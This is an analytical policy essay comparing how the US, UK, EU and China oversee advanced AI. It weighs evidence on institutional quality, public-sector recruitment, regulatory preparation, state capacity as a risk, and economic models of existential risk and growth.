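This was a fairly good performance. Defenders learned what to adopt before attackers learned where the weaknesses were, and an allied agency checked the claim. But it depended on two companies choosing to report their findings. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents, but no such treaty covers a discovery like this one. It is not publicly known when the EU or China learned of the weaknesses, though both use much of the same cryptography.

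Control over further research is also unsettled. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their work on cryptography and leave the rest to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their joint statement, the companies described tighter limits on access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

Cooperation between the same two allies had been worse in September, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the 17-day restriction had begun in early November instead, it would probably have lasted until after the launch.

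### Institutional quality or something else

General institutional quality explains little of this pattern. Britain and the United States have had similar World Bank scores for government effectiveness, with differences well within the margins of error, yet Britain gives its testing body six to eight times as much money. China scores lower than both but required pre-release checks years before either had anything comparable. The EU as a whole has no score, which leaves only three countries to compare. Even a perfect match between their scores and a ranking of their AI oversight would be weak evidence, because it would occur by chance one time in six.

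Political will fits the American case much better. In early June 2026 the president signed an order that ruled out compulsory licences for AI models. About two weeks later his administration used export law to impose one on a single company's models. American laws, agencies and staff had hardly changed in that time, so the people in charge must have changed their minds about what they wanted. This is the same kind of evidence as Fisman and Wang's comparison of one firm in different years, though it comes from only one case.

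Which methods a government can use depends on where developers are located. The US government could stop Anthropic's models because Anthropic is an American company. Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. Britain depends on goodwill for access to the models it tests. The EU also has few leading developers, but it can exclude a model from a very large market. The threat of exclusion is weaker when European firms and hospitals rely on the model.

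Rivalry between countries has led governments both to tighten and to loosen their control of AI. Competition with China is the main reason for the chip controls, and the June order against Anthropic was aimed at foreigners. But fear of falling behind led Trump to withdraw the first version of the executive order and encouraged the EU to delay some of its rules. So rivalry seems to affect what kind of control a government chooses more than how much control it has. It does not explain why the White House withheld models from Britain, a close ally.

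Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, studied eight countries, not including Britain, to explain why some govern AI centrally while others spread the work among local governments, companies and researchers. They concluded that rich countries tend to decentralise if their AI research is strong and centralise if it is weaker.

Their method, fuzzy-set analysis, gives each country a value between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a group, such as countries with strong research. If strong research is enough to produce decentralised governance, a country's value for decentralisation should be at least as high as its value for research. The test is

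consistency = Σ min(research, decentralisation) / Σ research

| Country | Research | Decentralisation | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| France | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| India | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Brazil | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Russia | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
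| Total | 3.38 | 3.76 | 2.91 |

The consistency is 2.91/3.38 = 0.86, above the cut-off of 0.8 that Sun and Chen used. Adding income to the condition doesn't change the figure, so strong research alone accounts for it. The result also depends on the United States and China. Without them, consistency falls to 1.23/1.60 = 0.77, below the cut-off. When Sun and Chen raised their cut-off to 0.85, high income and strong research were enough only if the country also had high ethical risks.

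A more serious difficulty is that the measure of decentralisation includes the number of open AI models, datasets and developer communities in a country. Countries with strong research will have more of these however they govern AI, so part of the link comes from the measure itself. Large countries also have more local governments to write AI policies.

The measure also captures who takes part in AI policy rather than who can stop a model. It rates China and the United States as the most decentralised of the eight, even though Chinese companies need state approval to launch a public chatbot and the US government shut down two models in less than a day. The study therefore modestly supports the idea that having AI developers shapes how a country governs AI, but it provides no evidence about how well the country does so.

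General competence may still matter for particular tasks, such as recruiting 100 technical specialists on civil service pay, which many governments could not do. But on the evidence of 2026, whether a government hosts the developers and what its leaders want are better guides to what it will do about advanced AI than its score for government effectiveness.

### The four governments compared

| Government | Known | Disputed | Not public |
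|---|---|---|---|
| United States | **Law:** no general federal law; three main bills pending. **Agency:** $10–15 million a year and no permanent head. **Inspection:** voluntary. **Correction:** export law stopped two models in June 2026 | Whether White House control strengthens or weakens the testing centre; how many chips smugglers take to China | The centre's recent assessments; the NSA's tests and what they cost |
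| United Kingdom | **Law:** none on frontier models. **Agency:** £60 million a year and over 100 technical staff. **Inspection:** skilled, but dependent on companies' consent. **Correction:** advice only | Whether voluntary access will last; whether testing should be compulsory | Many of the models tested, and what companies changed as a result |
| European Union | **Law:** binding duties, with fines and powers to withdraw a model. **Agency:** more than 125 staff in 2025, with many other tasks. **Inspection:** a legal right. **Correction:** new powers, still untested on a leading model | Whether delaying the high-risk rules was prudent or a concession to industry | How well the AI Office can test a frontier model |
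| China | **Law:** binding rules for public AI services. **Agency:** a strong internet regulator and a separate research network. **Inspection:** assessment before release, mainly of content. **Correction:** frequent action against products that break content rules | Whether these controls would restrain a dangerous model that the state found useful | Budgets and staff for AI safety; the results of assessments |

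## Building government capacity, and the case that it can make things worse

A government that wants to inspect reactors or test AI models has to hire people who could often earn more elsewhere. Higher pay should help, but it might also attract people who care only about the money. Ordinary pay records can't settle this, because well-paid jobs differ from badly paid ones in many other ways.

### Pay and recruits

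In 2011 the Mexican government set out to recruit 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The agents would identify gaps in public services and work with local authorities to fill them. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, 65 randomly selected recruitment sites advertised monthly salaries of 5,000 pesos (about $500), and the other 41 advertised 3,750. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

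Applicants at the high-wage sites had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service, so the higher pay did not put off public-spirited people. At the lower wage, 42.9 percent of those offered a job accepted, compared with 58 percent at the higher wage. Each extra ten kilometres from home cut acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the lower wage but had almost no effect at the higher one. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, estimate from these results that raising the wage by 10 percent would bring in about 20 percent more workers.

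The experiment did not follow the recruits into their jobs, so it doesn't show that they worked better. NBER's *Public Sector Personnel Management in Developing Countries* reports that unconditional pay rises for teachers did not improve their performance. Such rises are also expensive, because most of the money goes to existing staff, and better recruits arrive only as older staff retire. IGC's *Rewarding bureaucrats* adds that public employees in the poorest countries earn more than similar private-sector workers, so low pay cannot be the main reason those governments perform badly.

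Higher salaries are a better investment for a new safety agency than for a school system, because the agency has no existing staff to overpay. But the Mexican result came from young graduates choosing between modest wages, so it is weak evidence about how to recruit AI researchers, who would have to give up most of a very large salary.

Paying for results has worked better than unconditional pay rises. NBER describes a randomised experiment in 300 Indian schools in which linking even a small part of teachers' pay to performance improved pupils' learning. This is harder to apply to nuclear safety, because schools have test scores every year, while reactor meltdowns are too rare to be a regular measure of performance. An inspector paid for each fault found would have a reason to look for trivial ones.

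### Rules that slow good staff down

Good recruits achieve little if procedure prevents them from doing the work. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the non-profit Code for America and was a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, makes this argument in *Recoding America* (2023). Legislators and managers respond to each failure by adding rules, and hardly anyone removes the old ones. Officials then learn that following procedure protects their careers better than getting results.

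Her best example comes from California, where she helped lead a team sent to clear a backlog of unemployment claims in 2020. One claims processor who had worked there for 17 years still called himself the new guy, because the rules took even longer to master. The department had more money and had hired thousands of extra people, but this temporarily reduced its capacity because the new staff took their questions to the few colleagues who could handle difficult claims.

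Better technology can run into the same obstacle. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) mention a tax department that used a machine-learning system to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but follow-up was slow and inconsistent because the department had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

Pahlka's argument needs a limit, because some of the slowest procedures exist to stop officials from hiring relatives or punishing their enemies. Removing a rule raises capacity only if the abuse it prevented does not come back, and a reformer often can't tell which rules still prevent abuse.

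Changing a whole government is slow, and few countries' World Bank scores for government effectiveness changed measurably in twenty years. Specialist bodies can build capacity much faster. Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, under a venture capitalist who reported to the prime minister, and began vaccinating that December. Its AI institute was set up only in 2023. Such bodies are fast partly because ministers let them skip the usual procedures, so they depend on ministers' continued support. The American AI testing centre lost two directors within months, which shows how quickly that support can disappear.

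### Preparing before the danger is clear

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while they build the ability to regulate it well later. They assume that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do by then or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for it takes years.

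The last assumption is the most open to question, given how fast Britain set up its specialist bodies. A team of experts can start work within months, but legal powers take longer. California passed its transparency law for large AI developers in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Most of Winter and Bullock's measures would give governments information. Companies would report sensitive matters privately to an agency and publish the rest, and auditors would check whether companies followed their own safety plans. The Biden administration proposed a rule, which the government later abandoned, that would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Winter and Bullock also want the law to protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law, a protection American railway workers already have. It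 would probably have been legal for a company to release a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone.

Other measures would make it easier to act on the information. Governments would set security standards to keep foreign spies from stealing models, and recruit a reserve of private experts for emergencies. Agencies rather than legislatures would define which models a law covers. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

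Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. They reason that even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost a thousand times over. But when the stakes are that high, a mistake can cost as much as a success gains:

value of a measure = (chance it helps − chance it harms) × stakes − cost

If help and harm would be equally large, a measure with a 5 percent chance of helping and a 6 percent chance of harming is a bad idea even if it is free. Winter and Bullock exclude counterproductive measures, so their argument depends on being able to recognise them, but they also say that governments have been terrible at predicting technology. Their argument is much more convincing for a cheap reporting rule than for unlimited spending.

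Some critics fear that an agency with new powers will use them too early. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agency, and that collecting reports and testing models are hard to abuse. Others fear that the powers will come too late. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* made this objection to a similar plan by Anthropic's chief executive, who expected powerful AI within one or two years. It argued that if a light transparency law took almost three years, stricter rules are unlikely to take less time.

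The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives some idea of how useful early information could be. A regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the model's central estimate of research productivity, this takes about 17 of the 30 months available if all computing power goes to safety. If research is less than 57% as productive as that estimate, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

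The regulator does not know how productive safety research is. If it guards against a productivity close to the worst workable value, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. A regulator who knew the central estimate was right could keep both promises with a loss of 4.1 percent. These figures are based on a forecasting group's judgments rather than measurements, and the cap requires assessors who can estimate a monthly risk of catastrophe, which nobody can yet do reliably. But the model shows why a government might pay for better evidence before it writes strict rules.

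Winter and Bullock say less about regulatory capture. An AI regulator would depend on a few companies for access, technical information and recruits, and Britain has given its AI institute a performance target for hiring researchers from those companies. Supervision by elected politicians is a weak safeguard against capture, since Japan's nuclear regulator was captured while it was part of an elected government. Published reports and protected whistleblowers are probably better, because they let outsiders check what the agency has been told and whether it acted.

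### What capable states have built

One argument against building government capacity is that the most dangerous programmes in history needed very capable governments. The United States employed more than 100,000 people at a time on the Manhattan Project and had an atomic bomb within about three years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952. By the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

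The Soviet biological weapons programme is a worse case, because the Soviet Union expanded it after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of medicines, ran part of the programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

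In purely administrative terms, this huge programme was an achievement. Officials planned it, staffed it with scientists and kept it running in secret for almost two decades. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, also had money and trained scientists. But when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill.

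If the largest risks come from what states do deliberately, a more capable government could raise total risk even while making aircraft and power stations safer. Capacity built for safety can also serve other purposes. Staff who can tell whether an AI model is able to break into a network also know a good deal about using it to do so. The US National Security Agency, for example, both tests AI models and spies on foreign networks. Winter and Bullock think that skill at testing models is unlikely to lead to bad outcomes. That may be right for a small civilian institute, but it is less convincing for an intelligence agency.

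Many capable states have also given up nuclear or biological weapons or chosen not to build them. Sweden worked on a nuclear bomb after the Second World War and gave it up in the 1960s. Japan and Germany could have built one but did not. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990. Pakistan and North Korea, which score poorly for government effectiveness, built nuclear weapons by concentrating their resources. A general effectiveness score would have been a poor guide to which countries built them.

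### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson, who co-wrote the settler mortality study, offer a theory of when strong states are dangerous. *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) compares the power of the state with the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise, protest, sue and vote out their rulers. When the state is much stronger than society, it becomes a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. People living under a state that is too weak, an "absent Leviathan", face feuds, warlords or oppressive customs.

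Liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a despotic state and an absent one, where state and society are both strong. To stay there, state and society have to grow stronger together. If a government becomes better at tracing people, citizens need better ways to find out whom it is tracing and to stop it. China roughly fits the description of a despotic state, since it scored far higher for government effectiveness than for voice and accountability in the World Bank's figures for 2010.

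Justin Bullock and colleagues apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. They think AGI could push a free country out of the corridor on either side.

AGI could make a state despotic by making surveillance cheap and replacing officials who use their own judgment. A government that wants to break the law today needs clerks, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them refuse or tell a journalist. Software that makes the same decisions may not refuse illegal orders or expose them. The state becomes too weak if companies, criminals or other private groups gain the new abilities faster than it does. It then can't enforce its laws against them, and people stop regarding it as legitimate.

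To prevent both failures, Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping people in meaningful control of automated agencies, using technology that protects privacy, and giving citizens new ways to take part in decisions. Winter and Bullock also take the danger seriously, and left wider emergency powers off their list. They cite a dispute in which, by their account, the US Department of War misused powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract. They suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

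The theory is hard to test, because nobody has measured where the corridor's edges lie and it is easy to place a country inside or outside it once its history is known. The theory also doesn't support keeping governments weak, since weak states fail too. In practice, it implies adding a check with each new power. An agency that gains the right to block an AI model, for example, could be required to publish its reasons and defend them in court.

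### Growth, risk and the response of policy

Some economists think that growing wealth will eventually make societies safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model the yearly chance of a catastrophe that permanently ends civilisation. They call this the hazard rate, δ (delta), and write it as

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of that maximum, so consumption is A × x. They give up the remaining share, 1 − x, for safety, either by paying for things such as disease monitoring or by forgoing profitable but risky products. The constant δ̄ sets the general level of risk, α is how strongly risk rises with technology, and β is how strongly risk falls when people consume a smaller share.

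In Aschenbrenner's earlier version, the hazard depended on consumption and on the production of safety goods. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology, not consumption, plausibly drives the worst risks. The newer equation includes technology directly. It also assumes that β is larger than α, so a society that keeps consumption constant and spends all further growth on safety becomes safer.

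Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with α = 1, β = 2 and δ̄ = 0.00012, and in their units today's technology level is about 9. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, so it doubles in 35 years. The last row of the table adds to their model a government that wastes half of what people give up for safety.

| Situation | Technology (A) | Share consumed (x) | Consumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
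| Today | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.11% |
| Technology doubles, nothing goes to safety | 18 | 1 | 18 | 0.22% |
| Technology doubles, 30% goes to safety | 18 | 0.7 | 12.6 | 0.11% |
| Technology doubles, 50% goes to safety | 18 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.05% |
| The same, but half the safety spending is wasted | 18 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.12% |

The fourth row is 0.00012 × 18 × 0.5² = 0.00054, or about 0.05 percent a year. In the last row only a quarter of output reduces risk, so 0.75 replaces 0.5 and the result is 0.12 percent. People in that country give up half of what they could consume and still face slightly more risk than today.

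In this model, technology alone only raises the risk. The risk falls because a planner responds to it. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose becomes more valuable, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the simulation, the planner starts to act about 25 years from now, and civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Even with ideal policy, the risk falls by only 0.4 percent a year in the long run, which halves it about every 170 years.

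If nobody ever responds, the hazard keeps doubling every 35 years. The chance of a catastrophe within the next century is then about 29 percent, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

Weak institutions could also reverse the paper's best-known conclusion, that faster growth usually makes long-term survival more likely because it shortens the dangerous period. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls over time t as (1 + t)⁻² because safety measures improve. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all future time, and the chance of survival is e⁻², or 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total has no limit and the chance of survival is zero. A government that can't adjust its safety policy to new technology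 therefore has a reason to want slower growth.

Real governments probably do not behave like the planner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination, for example, could prevent the response, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research arguing that current policy on existential risk is far from optimal. They also find that faster growth can raise or lower the total risk when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", which still allows for growth that is too fast. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of the earlier version, argues that its conclusions are not very robust because one simple equation represents everything that affects the risk. The model is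 best read as an account of what good policy could achieve, and it gives no evidence that governments will adopt such policy.

### Ability, aims and restraint

A single score for institutional quality can hide three separate properties: what a government can do, what it wants to do, and what others can stop it from doing. The Soviet Union of the 1970s could protect its people from anthrax, but its leaders wanted anthrax as a weapon, and no court, newspaper or parliament could stop them.

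Evidence on ability is the easiest to collect. It includes ICAO's audits, direct tests, such as whether an agency's staff can identify flawed AI models, and records of which projects a government finished. The World Bank's government effectiveness score also mostly concerns ability.

An assessor can judge a government's aims by what it pays for and what it lets others verify. A signature alone is weak evidence, as the Soviet Union showed by breaking a treaty that provided for no routine inspections. South Africa's decision to disarm was much more believable because the country let international inspectors examine its former nuclear weapons programme. Aims can also change within weeks, as American policy on AI did in June 2026, so evidence of them goes out of date faster than evidence of ability.

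The World Bank's scores for voice and accountability and for the rule of law are some evidence of restraint, but a high score is not enough to establish it. The United States was a democracy when it built the atomic bomb, yet it hid the project from most of Congress. More specific evidence would be whether a safety inspector can close a government laboratory, whether officials who report a secret danger keep their jobs, and whether a court or parliament has ever stopped the government's leaders from doing something dangerous.
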